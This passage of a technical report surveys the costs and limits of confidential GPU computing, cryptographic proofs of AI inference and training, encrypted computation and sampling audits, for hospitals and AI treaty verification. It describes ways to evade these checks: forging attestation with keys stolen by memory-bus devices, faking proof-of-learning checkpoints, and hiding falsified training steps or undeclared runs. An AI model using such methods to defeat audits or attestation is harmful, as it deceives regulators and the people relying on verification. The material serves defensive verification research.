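The largest model needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Combining the data into fewer, larger packages cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. The worst slowdown therefore came partly from default software settings, even in 2025.

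Blackwell has since made encrypted links between GPUs a standard feature, and the worst training slowdown that Khan and colleagues measured on real hardware was 24%. The two studies trained different models and divided the work differently, so the improvement is not all due to the chip. Even so, the 2025 multiples are a poor guide to slowdowns on current hardware.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, mainly because encryption slowed the loading of each model. Loading is still slow on the newer Blackwell chips. Khan and colleagues measured 3.5 gigabytes a second with protection and 51.6 without, so a 100-gigabyte model would take 29 seconds to load instead of two. A service that keeps one model in memory would face this delay only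 once, but a hospital that switches between many specialist models would face it throughout the day.

| Test | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Swapping models in and out | 31–41% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8-billion-parameter model | 35–63%, as reported |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Two models at full load | 15% and 17% |
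| Khan and colleagues, stock software | One B200 | 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| Khan and colleagues, tuned software | Eight B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | 397-billion-parameter model | 1–7.5% |

The slowdown from confidential computing is largely settled for inference on a single Blackwell server. A careful operator can expect to lose a few per cent of speed on most large models, and more when answers are short.

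### Beyond a single server

The largest published test of confidential training on real hardware appears to be by Khan and colleagues, who used eight GPUs in one server. The largest AI models train on thousands of GPUs. Data takes a different route between servers than within one, so results from a single server are a poor guide to how a cluster will perform.

Normally a network card can read from and write to GPU memory directly. Khan and colleagues found that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU, using the slow encrypted path at both ends. They did not measure the effect, but a rough calculation gives a sense of its size. At two bytes per parameter, an update for their 41-billion-parameter model is 82 gigabytes. Sending it through one encrypted path would take about 8 seconds, half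 as long as the training step itself, even at 10 gigabytes a second, the higher of two speeds they give for that path. The methods that developers use to train over slow connections would also help here.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, could remove the bounce buffer by letting a confidential virtual machine give a GPU or network card direct access to its memory over an encrypted connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as an option for Blackwell with compatible processors and firmware. But Khan and colleagues say the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for the system they tested.

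Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is meant to protect a whole rack. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors with "near-native performance", but gives no rack-scale measurements. No independent tests appear to have been published either. The Blackwell percentages may not carry over to Rubin. According to VentureBeat's figures, each Rubin GPU has 2.5 times the computing power of a GPU in a comparable Blackwell rack but only twice the NVLink speed. Communication could therefore take up a larger share of each step, making any slowdown from encryption more noticeable. Even if the rack works as described, training on 10,000 GPUs would take 139 racks and still depend on the connections between them.

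In October 2026 Nvidia also announced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a customer rent a whole physical server and protect it from the data centre's owner without a virtual machine. *NVIDIAがコンフィデンシャル・ベアメタルを発表、RubinやDSX OSで築く機密AI基盤* (林, 2026) reports that ten cloud companies plan to support it, including Google Cloud on GB300 NVL72 machines. Customers can bring their own operating system and drivers, but they must do engineering work that a cloud company would normally do.

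### Debugging, administrators and failed checks

Confidential mode makes faults harder to find. Engineers usually diagnose a slow GPU by reading its performance counters, but an attacker could use the same counters to infer what the GPU is doing. Confidential mode therefore turns them off, along with a hardware debugging port. Nvidia provides a separate developer mode that keeps the encryption and restores the counters. This helps with faults that engineers can reproduce in a test, but not with faults that appear only in production, for example on a hospital's real data.

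The restrictions can also interfere with software that times several versions of a calculation and selects the fastest. Confidential mode disables the timers such software normally uses, so Khan and colleagues had to switch to another clock to avoid selections based on bad measurements.

Many large clusters use Kubernetes, a program that starts and manages workloads across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data, even after the machine has passed attestation. A key release policy therefore has to cover the cluster's management tools as well as its chips. EnclaveX, the system they built, gives the decryption keys only to an approved application and stops administrators from copying its memory. It caused no measurable slowdown in inference and added about 15 milliseconds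 to attestation.

Failed attestations could be the biggest practical problem at scale. Schambach and colleagues had to skip one signature check because their Intel system was a pre-production model. They also ignored some GPU measurements that their verification software did not recognise. This is reasonable in a speed test, but a hospital that did the same would weaken the security guarantee that attestation is meant to provide.

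Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and a healthy server fails its attestation check once in every thousand start-ups. If failures are independent, all 1,250 servers pass on the first attempt 29% of the time. The operator could keep spare servers or retry the check, but a routine update like the one that made Li and colleagues' service fail its check could affect every server at once and leave thousands of GPUs idle. None of these benchmarks measured how often healthy machines fail attestation or how long recovery takes.

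## The measured cost of proofs and encrypted computation

Confidential computing slows most large models by only a few per cent on current chips, but everyone who relies on it has to trust the chip maker. Other methods replace much of that trust with mathematics. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation keep data hidden while a model processes it. Auditors can also re-run a random sample of the work, which takes far less computation but catches cheating only with some probability.

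Proofs and homomorphic encryption solve different problems. The laboratory in the earlier example could prove that it ran version 3 of its model, but it would have to read the hospitals' scans to do so. Homomorphic encryption would hide the scans from the laboratory without showing which model it ran.

### Turning a language model into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round at almost every step. The developer therefore first builds an integer version of the model in which every rounding has exactly one correct result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

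The provider then commits to the weights. It encodes them with an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight changes a large share of the encoded data, and hashes that data into one short value. Publishing that value fixes the weights. When a request arrives, the provider runs the model and commits to the intermediate results in the same way. For a request of 4,096 tokens, Sable's commitments cover about 117 billion numbers, including the weights.

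These numbers must satisfy a set of equations. For example, each entry of a matrix product must equal the corresponding sum of products. For steps such as exponentials, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Nobody wants to check billions of equations one at a time. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose the provider claims that

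$$S=\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

where $g$ is a polynomial built from the committed numbers. The provider sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which leaves $x_1$ open and adds up the rest. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=S$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the provider to justify $g_1(r_1)$ instead. Each round removes one variable, so 30 rounds shrink a sum of a billion terms to the single value $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$. The verifier checks that value against the commitment by opening a few random positions.

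If $S$ is false, the provider has to send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so the chance of getting away with it over $n$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{nd}{|F|}$$

where $|F|$ is how many values the verifier can choose from. With 30 rounds, degree 3 and the roughly $2^{124}$ values that Sable uses, this is about $4\times10^{-36}$. Solberg puts the error of the whole protocol at $2^{-103}$, or about $10^{-31}$. In practice a hash of the earlier messages replaces the verifier's random choices, so the provider can make the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

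Sable does its arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime $p$ of about 2.1 billion, so two numbers that differ by $p$ count as equal. Without a further check, a dishonest provider could swap one for the other and change the model's answer while every equation still held. Sable's proofs therefore also show that each quantity is too small to allow such a swap.

The proof shows that the committed weights, with this prompt and random seed, produce exactly these tokens. Somebody still has to vouch that the commitment belongs to the model the regulator approved, and the proof covers only this reply, not what other customers received.

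### Proofs of inference in 2026

An earlier system, zkLLM (2024), took under 15 minutes to prove a single inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, though newer hardware may account for part of the difference.

The largest model with published practical proving speeds appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that proves the model's output without revealing its weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check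 on an ordinary processor. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as normal serving on eight H100s on average, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Only one previous system had proved this model's output, and it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second mostly measures how fast it works through context. Solberg points out that each proof by default checks only one token, the one the model ranks most likely after the 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when a provider cuts a reply short. Solberg built a rival system, but anyone can check these points in FlashProve's public code.

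Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random sampling and the rule for when to stop. On one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU, a 4,096-token sequence took 92.5 seconds to prove and 19 seconds to check, and the proof was 135 mebibytes. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds to prove. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, proving the shorter sequence costs 6.4 cents. A hospital that wanted proofs for 1,000 such requests a day would need 26 GPU-hours daily, which two GPUs could supply, and would pay $64 a day.

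The slowdown from proofs depends heavily on the workload. Solberg gives it as 41 to 50 times, compared with his own software for serving the integer model. Compared with a faster standard program, it is about 90 times. Both figures come from sequences that were nearly all prompt, with only 16 generated tokens. Generating text one token at a time is much slower than reading a prompt, but it hardly changes the cost of the proof. By Solberg's timings, a 4,096-token sequence with 1,024 generated tokens would take about 39 seconds to run with no other requests on the server, and the proof would take little more than twice that time. A busy server shares each GPU among many requests, which would raise the ratio in GPU time again.

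The integer model also differs from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard text collection. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg found that scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. FlashProve's integer model differs from the original at 7 to 9% of positions. The losses are modest, but a hospital that validated the original model for diagnosis would have to validate the integer version separately.

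Providers that keep their model weights secret can't use Sable as it stands, because its proofs reveal a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but each commitment covers only about 16 million requests, and the provider then needs another 39 minutes to prepare a new one.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the integer model by proving replies from ordinary, unmodified servers. Proving a model of just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that the proof hides everything is incomplete. Other researchers have focused on making proofs smaller. *NanoZK* (2026) reduces them to less than 4 kilobytes for each half of a layer, but it was tested only on layers no larger than those of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference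 of Models* (2025) converted a DeepSeek model into a form with proofs of constant size.

A proof removes the chip maker from the trusted computing base, but the verifier's software stays in it. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are separate versions, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise they match. A bug in the fast verifier could make it accept a false proof. A bug in the program that makes the proofs is less dangerous to the customer, because a bad proof should fail the check, but such a bug could leak the weights.

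With this much overhead, a provider would prove only a sample of its replies. At a slowdown of 72 times, proving one reply in a thousand adds about 7% to the computing bill, and proving one in a hundred adds 72%. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which the regulator had picked. Bing-Jyue Chen described at the *AViD Workshop 2026* how the gap between proving and running a model has narrowed over two years, which makes real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

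### Proofs of training

A proof of training shows that a particular algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced a committed model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training substantially harder than proving inference, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and much of the process is random.

Published proving times are long even for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to prove. Proofs of inference now cost roughly 50 times as much as the inference itself. If proofs of training someday reached the same ratio, proving a $100 million run would still cost $5 billion. Proofs of training may become practical sooner for simpler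 models. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies them to XGBoost, a popular method that uses decision trees.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. With 512 tokens of text, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

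A regulator could use this for rules of the form "the model must pass this test". But the regulator couldn't tell from the score how much computation or whose data went into the model, and the developer could still game the test. Even a full proof of training shows only that the committed data produced the committed model, not that the patients whose data was used consented.

### Running a model on encrypted data

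With homomorphic encryption, a hospital encrypts a scan, the laboratory computes on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the answer. The encryption preserves addition and multiplication:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(x)+\mathrm{Enc}(y)\to\mathrm{Enc}(x+y),\qquad \mathrm{Enc}(x)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(y)\to\mathrm{Enc}(xy)$$

Most of a neural network consists of these two operations. Engineers replace the rest, such as exponentials and divisions, with polynomials that give nearly the same values. A ciphertext becomes unreadable after too many multiplications, so the laboratory has to refresh it regularly with a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping.

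The laboratory never sees the scan, and this privacy does not depend on hardware that hides data from its owner. But the laboratory could run a model that needs less computation, or no model at all, and the hospital could not tell without an additional proof. Whoever holds the decryption key can read everything, so hospitals that pool their data need to split the key so that no single hospital can decrypt another's records.

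NEXUS, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues described in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2025), ran a version of BERT in 37 seconds on GPUs and sent 164 megabytes over the network. BERT has about 110 million parameters and classifies text rather than generating it. Without encryption, a GPU does the same work in milliseconds, so NEXUS is thousands of times slower. A chatbot would have to repeat a much larger calculation for every token it generates.

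Dedicated chips could narrow the gap. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated one, Heracles, and reported speeds up to about 5,000 times those of an ordinary server processor on encrypted operations. The gain over GPUs, which the faster systems already use, would be much smaller. A large language model might also still run too slowly to be useful, even if the basic operations are fast.

### Splitting data between computers

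In secure multi-party computation, the hospital splits each number $x$ into two random-looking shares with $x = x_1 + x_2$ and gives one to each of two computers. Neither share reveals anything alone. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares. Multiplication needs help: the computers receive shares of random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c=ab$ in advance. They reveal to each other only the masked differences $d=x-a$ and $e=y-b$, and then use

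$$xy = de + d\,b + e\,a + c$$

to compute shares of the answer. Because $a$ and $b$ are random and used once, $d$ and $e$ give nothing away.

Every such exchange has to cross the network. A model with 32 layers that needs 50 exchanges per layer would make 1,600 exchanges for each token. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to get from Italy to Finland, the computers would spend 48 seconds per token waiting, however fast they were. Putting them in the same building removes the delay but makes it easier for one operator to take both shares.

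Dong, Lu and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that three computers took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a prompt of eight tokens, the computers exchanged nearly two gigabytes. SIGMA, also from 2023, used GPUs and random numbers prepared in advance to run a 13-billion-parameter model once in 44 seconds. The two systems used different hardware and different numbers of parties, so these figures are weak evidence about which method is better. Both systems assume that the computers follow the protocol and that their operators don't combine their shares.

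Researchers have also tried to use the same privacy-preserving methods to check the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes hiding a kind of fingerprint in the protected calculation so that the customer can tell whether the provider ran the right model. With SIGMA, one pass through Llama-2-7B was about 15 times faster than with the best zero-knowledge method the paper considered, but the check gives weaker guarantees than a proof.

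### Checking a random share of the work

An auditor who can see the model and data can check the work by repeating some of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this for training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and records which data it used between them. For some of the intervals between checkpoints, the auditor repeats the training from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next.

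A developer could leave a secret training run out of these records. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore proposes that each chip occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer submits a transcript of each declared run, and inspectors choose chips at random and check that their logged hashes appear in a transcript. They then re-run parts of the transcript to check that it describes real training. If a chip has spent weeks on something undeclared, its hashes won't match any transcript. This method requires less of the hardware than a guarantee processor does, but someone still has to stop the owner from altering the chip's log.

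If an auditor checks each step independently with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ falsified steps is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If the auditor checks a random $q=1\%$ of the steps and 500 are falsified, the chance of checking at least one falsified step is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. With 50 falsified steps, the chance falls to 39%, and the auditor would have to check almost 9% of the run to raise it to 99%.

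The calculation assumes that the auditor can check any single step, which requires a checkpoint for each one. One copy of a 400-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 80 petabytes. If the developer saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, the run would have 100 stretches, and an auditor checking 1% of it would check one. A developer who put all 500 falsified steps into the same stretch would have a 99% chance of escaping. Auditors can improve their odds by also checking stretches where the weights changed unusually fast.

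The method works best against cheating that takes a lot of computation, such as hiding a second training run, and is much weaker against a back door that takes only a few steps to add. Attackers can also fake the records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes how to construct checkpoints that pass the audit with less computation than training the model takes.

Random checks are even faster for inference. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals the ones along randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one inference with Llama-2-7B. But the check covers only a tiny part of the calculation, so a change that affects few values could easily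 pass. It also reveals the weights along the chosen paths.

### Why honest chips can disagree

Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8+1$ rounds back to $10^8$, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the same chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once. In a language model, one changed token can change all the later ones. In training, each step starts from the previous result, so small differences can grow.

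The auditor could accept small differences, but a dishonest developer can hide changes inside the tolerance. *VeriLLM* (2025) notes that providers may quietly lower a model's numerical precision or remove some of its weights. A tolerance wide enough to cover the normal differences between chips might also miss some of these changes. Song tested this approach for false alarms and found none in about 3.8 million checks on five models, but all the checks ran on Blackwell chips.

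Small training runs can be reproduced exactly on different types of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) demonstrated this for GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU. The trainer calculates with extra precision and records how it rounded borderline values, which lets an auditor reproduce the run. Exact reproduction also means that disputes take little compute to settle. If two parties disagree about a run of 100,000 steps, they can compare checkpoints at the halfway point, then keep halving the range that contains the first mismatch. This finds the first disputed step within 17 comparisons, and a referee has to repeat only that step.

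| Method | Slowdown or time | Largest model in the tests described | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference, public weights (Sable) | 41–50 times the integer model; about 90 times a faster server program; one RTX PRO 6000 | 32 billion parameters | The verifier's software; the link between commitment and model |
| Proof of inference, secret weights (FlashProve) | 72–94 times the GPU time; H100s | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | As above |
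| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 131 seconds for the main operations, 512 tokens | 13 billion | As above, plus the auditor's choice of test |
| Proof of training (Kaizen) | 15 minutes per step | VGG-11 | The verifier's software; the origin of the data |
| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS) | 37 seconds per pass, thousands of times slower; GPUs | 110 million | The key holder; the server, to run the right model |
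| Multi-party computation (SIGMA) | 44 seconds per pass; GPUs | 13 billion | Operators who follow the protocol and don't collude; the source of the random numbers |
| Opening random paths (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | Milliseconds | 7 billion | That cheating affects enough of the calculation |
| Re-running 1% of training | About 1% more computing, plus storage | 117 million with exact agreement | An auditor who can see the weights and data |

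The rows come from different hardware and workloads, so only large gaps between them mean much.

### Claims these methods can support now

The best-supported claim is that a particular reply came from a particular committed model. A regulator could require proofs for a random sample of replies today, if the provider serves the integer version. Constantin mentions a broader use, in which regulators check that a provider's chips serve only approved models. Proofs alone can't establish that, because the provider could answer the sampled requests with the approved model and use its other chips for something else. The regulator would also need an account of the data centre's whole capacity.

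Claims about test scores are almost as feasible to prove. The largest model Liang and colleagues used had 13 billion parameters, but computing a test score is a kind of inference, and FlashProve already proves inference for a much larger model.

Cryptographic proofs of claims about training, such as "this model took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations", require too much computation to be practical. An auditor could support such a claim by re-running samples of the training if the developer cooperates and gives access to the weights and data, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment. Between rival states, the findings would be too easy to dispute, because different chips can produce different results and the logs might be incomplete.

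Encrypted computation can protect patients' data when the model is small or the result can wait, but it is too slow for conversation with a large model. Simple statistics are much faster, because adding up secret shares takes almost no computation. If the permit allows only the total number of patients with a disease, hospitals could compute that total now without trusting any chip maker's hardware. At least three hospitals would need to take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

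## What security tests show about trusted hardware

Cryptographic proofs and encrypted computation are still too slow for most work with large models, so policy-bound compute depends mainly on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Chip makers design TEEs on the assumption that the host might run malicious software but won't open the server and tamper with its circuits. That is reasonable when a hospital rents a machine from a large cloud company, which would lose business if caught tampering, but not under an AI treaty or an export control, where the host may be the company or government that the rules are supposed to restrain.

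### Attacks on server memory

In 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail. Both attacks require physical access, because someone has to fit a small device between a server's memory and its processor. Battering RAM works on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5, so it also affects the latest protection from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP). The TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts, according to SecurityWeek.

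The TEE.fail team extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. The team forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum overview *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The stolen keys also defeated attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because it relies on the processor's TEE. In the hospital example, a dishonest operator could forge a report that the approved program is running, receive the keys to the scans, and read the scans on an unprotected machine.

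*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks to the way current servers encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the chip produces the same ciphertext both times, which leaks information. An earlier version of Intel's SGX for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. The encryption circuits are built into the chip, so a software update can't fix chips already in use.

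Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) declined to enter Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, saying its memory encryption was never meant to detect tampering by someone with physical access. It did recommend an integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Its later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), leaves the policy unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* does the same for an attack similar to Battering RAM.

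AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware released in December 2025 against a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on AMD's security processor, even though AMD considered that attack out of scope too. AMD treats flaws that let a server's administrator attack through software as ordinary vulnerabilities. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists a catalogue number and a schedule of fixes for one such flaw. According to Asad and colleagues, the attack mentioned earlier, which extracted the secret behind the signing keys on an early generation of AMD chips, used only software and needed no physical access.

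The manufacturers' position is consistent, since they never promised protection against a hostile host with physical access. But policy-bound compute needs that protection whenever the host is the party being restrained. Intel advises anyone relying on a machine to understand how well its owner protects it physically. Ordinary attestation doesn't help, because it identifies the chip and the software but not the building or who can enter it.

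### Proving who looks after a machine

Engineers have proposed several ways to add the missing information. AMD's version replaces the chip's own signing key with one tied to a cloud provider. The provider requests a key for a particular machine and firmware version, and AMD derives it from a secret seed it keeps for each enrolled provider. Once the provider installs the key, the machine uses it to sign attestation reports. AMD's certificate ties those reports to the provider, so an outsider with an AMD server at home can't pass off that server's reports as the provider's. The certificate also omits the chip's serial number, which some providers prefer to keep private. AMD offers these keys only to cloud providers, so a hospital or an inspection agency probably couldn't get its own.

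Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, adds a separate signed document and doesn't change the chip's key. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes the format. The owner collects an identifier from each machine. Either the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager then signs a statement that the machine with this identifier belongs to a named organisation. Intel doesn't sign it. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then looks for the same identifier in the endorsement. If it finds a match, it passes the owner's name to the customer, who decides whether to trust that owner. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers.

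An endorsement can remain valid after the server it covers changes owners. Intel's software gives it a default lifetime of five years, and the format has no built-in way to cancel it early. If a cloud company sold a server after two years, the buyer could present a valid endorsement in the company's name for another three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes, with renewals timed to Intel's security updates.

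Data Center Execution Assurance uses a second security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which many servers already have. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed it to stop an attacker who runs a job on their own machine but forwards TPM statements from an honest machine in a data centre. The strictest version works as follows:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers.
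2. When a server starts, it records hashes of its firmware and hypervisor in the TPM.
3. The server creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match the approved values.
4. The customer's confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation report.
5. The verifier checks the provider's certificate and both signed statements, and confirms that the key and the overlapping measurements agree.

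This version also checks the operator's hypervisor, which an ownership endorsement doesn't. A dishonest provider could run a modified hypervisor on properly endorsed hardware and look for clues about what the protected program is doing. With Rezabek and colleagues' design, the modification would change the recorded hashes, and the signing key would stop working.

Rezabek and colleagues proved the design secure against an attacker who controls all the software but can't forge the hardware's signatures. An attacker who steals a key with TEE.fail can forge them. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining their design with Intel's endorsements. This should help because a stolen key is tied to the identifier of the processor it came from, and the attacker's own processor wouldn't be on the provider's list.

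Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not use a TPM and lets any organisation vouch for its machines. The organisation reads each processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker, puts it in a standard certificate and signs the certificate with its own key. After an ordinary attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation evidence. The organisation can also withdraw a compromised or sold machine by publishing a list of cancelled certificates, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

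In tests, TEE Anchor added 5.2 milliseconds to the verifier's check on Intel TDX and 5.5 milliseconds on SGX. This made the TDX check 36% longer but the SGX check only 4.5% longer, because the SGX check already included a call to a remote Microsoft service. Sakurai contrasts these times with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues measured for producing a signed TPM statement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because TEE Anchor's times are for checking a certificate that already exists. Either delay is trivial for a model that takes half a minute to load, but half a second would matter if a policy required a fresh check before every query.

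| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Checks the host's software? | Time measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | AMD and an enrolled cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP | No | – |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager | Intel SGX and TDX | No | – |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider that certifies the TPM | Prototype on Intel TDX | Yes, in the strictest version | About 300 ms with a virtual TPM, 550 ms with a physical one |
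| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own signing key | Intel and AMD; Arm in emulation only | No | About 5 ms on TDX and SGX |

All four remedies again require trust in a named organisation, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. None of them detects a memory device in the organisation's own data centre. Rezabek and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack. That assumption is reasonable for the two hospitals. They no longer have to worry that an unknown person with a $1,000 device is impersonating Google, but they still have to trust Google's guards and technicians.

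The same bet makes little sense when a government wants to restrain an AI developer that owns its data centre. The developer could truthfully endorse every chip as its own without revealing whether it had tampered with them. An outside inspectorate would have to sign the certificates instead, which TEE Anchor would allow because anyone the verifier trusts can issue them. Inspectors could visit the building, read the identifiers, seal the servers and sign certificates that expire before the next visit. But a certificate can't show what happened after the inspectors left. Even a location check that the owner couldn't falsify would add little, because someone can tamper with a chip without moving it.

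The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project despite the similar name, comes closer to independent inspection. Several organisations jointly keep a register of processors and their locations. Adding a machine takes a majority vote, and members may have to witness the machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each organisation sign for itself. The expense seems justified for a treaty, because no member could add its own machines without other members' agreement.

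An attacker could also steal a machine's key before the machine reaches the guarded building, for example in a warehouse, and later use the key elsewhere. The identifier would match, and the certificate would be valid. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the relevant platform information when they install a machine. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the machine by then.

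### Flaws in approved programs

Even on a well-guarded machine, the approved program may have a security hole. Suppose the hospitals' program uses a common software library to open scans, and a malformed scan makes the library write outside its assigned memory. An attacker who can submit scans might then take control of the program and read the other hospital's data, while the hardware would still report the approved measurement.

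Hackers can look for such holes with automated tools. Ansari cites research in which a tool automatically found flaws in the interfaces of small TEEs that engineers had previously found and fixed only by manual analysis. Defenders can test their programs too, but testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws. An engineer writes a precise property, such as "the program never reads or writes outside its own memory". A person or an AI proves that the program has this property for every input covered, and a small checking program confirms each step of the proof. Users have to trust only the checker and the wording of the property, not whoever wrote the proof.

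Such proofs have historically taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, which no small hospital could afford. AI systems that write the proofs could greatly reduce the cost.

Even then, a proof covers a narrower claim than "this library is secure". It might show, for example, that a program that does one thing at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program with no memory errors could still send a patient's name to the wrong recipient. The hospitals would need a separate proof to rule that out, and they would first have to define "wrong recipient" precisely.

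Users also need to connect the proof to the attestation. A proof may cover the source code, but the chip measures the compiled program, and a faulty compiler can introduce an error. The hospitals could rebuild the verified source, compute the measurement and release their keys only to that build, but they would still have to trust the compiler unless the proof also covered the machine code. The virtual machine also contains an operating system with millions of lines of unverified code. A smaller system would leave less to trust, but would be less convenient and less compatible. A software proof also assumes that the hardware works as specified, so it does not protect against TEE.fail.

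### Cryptography that nobody can update

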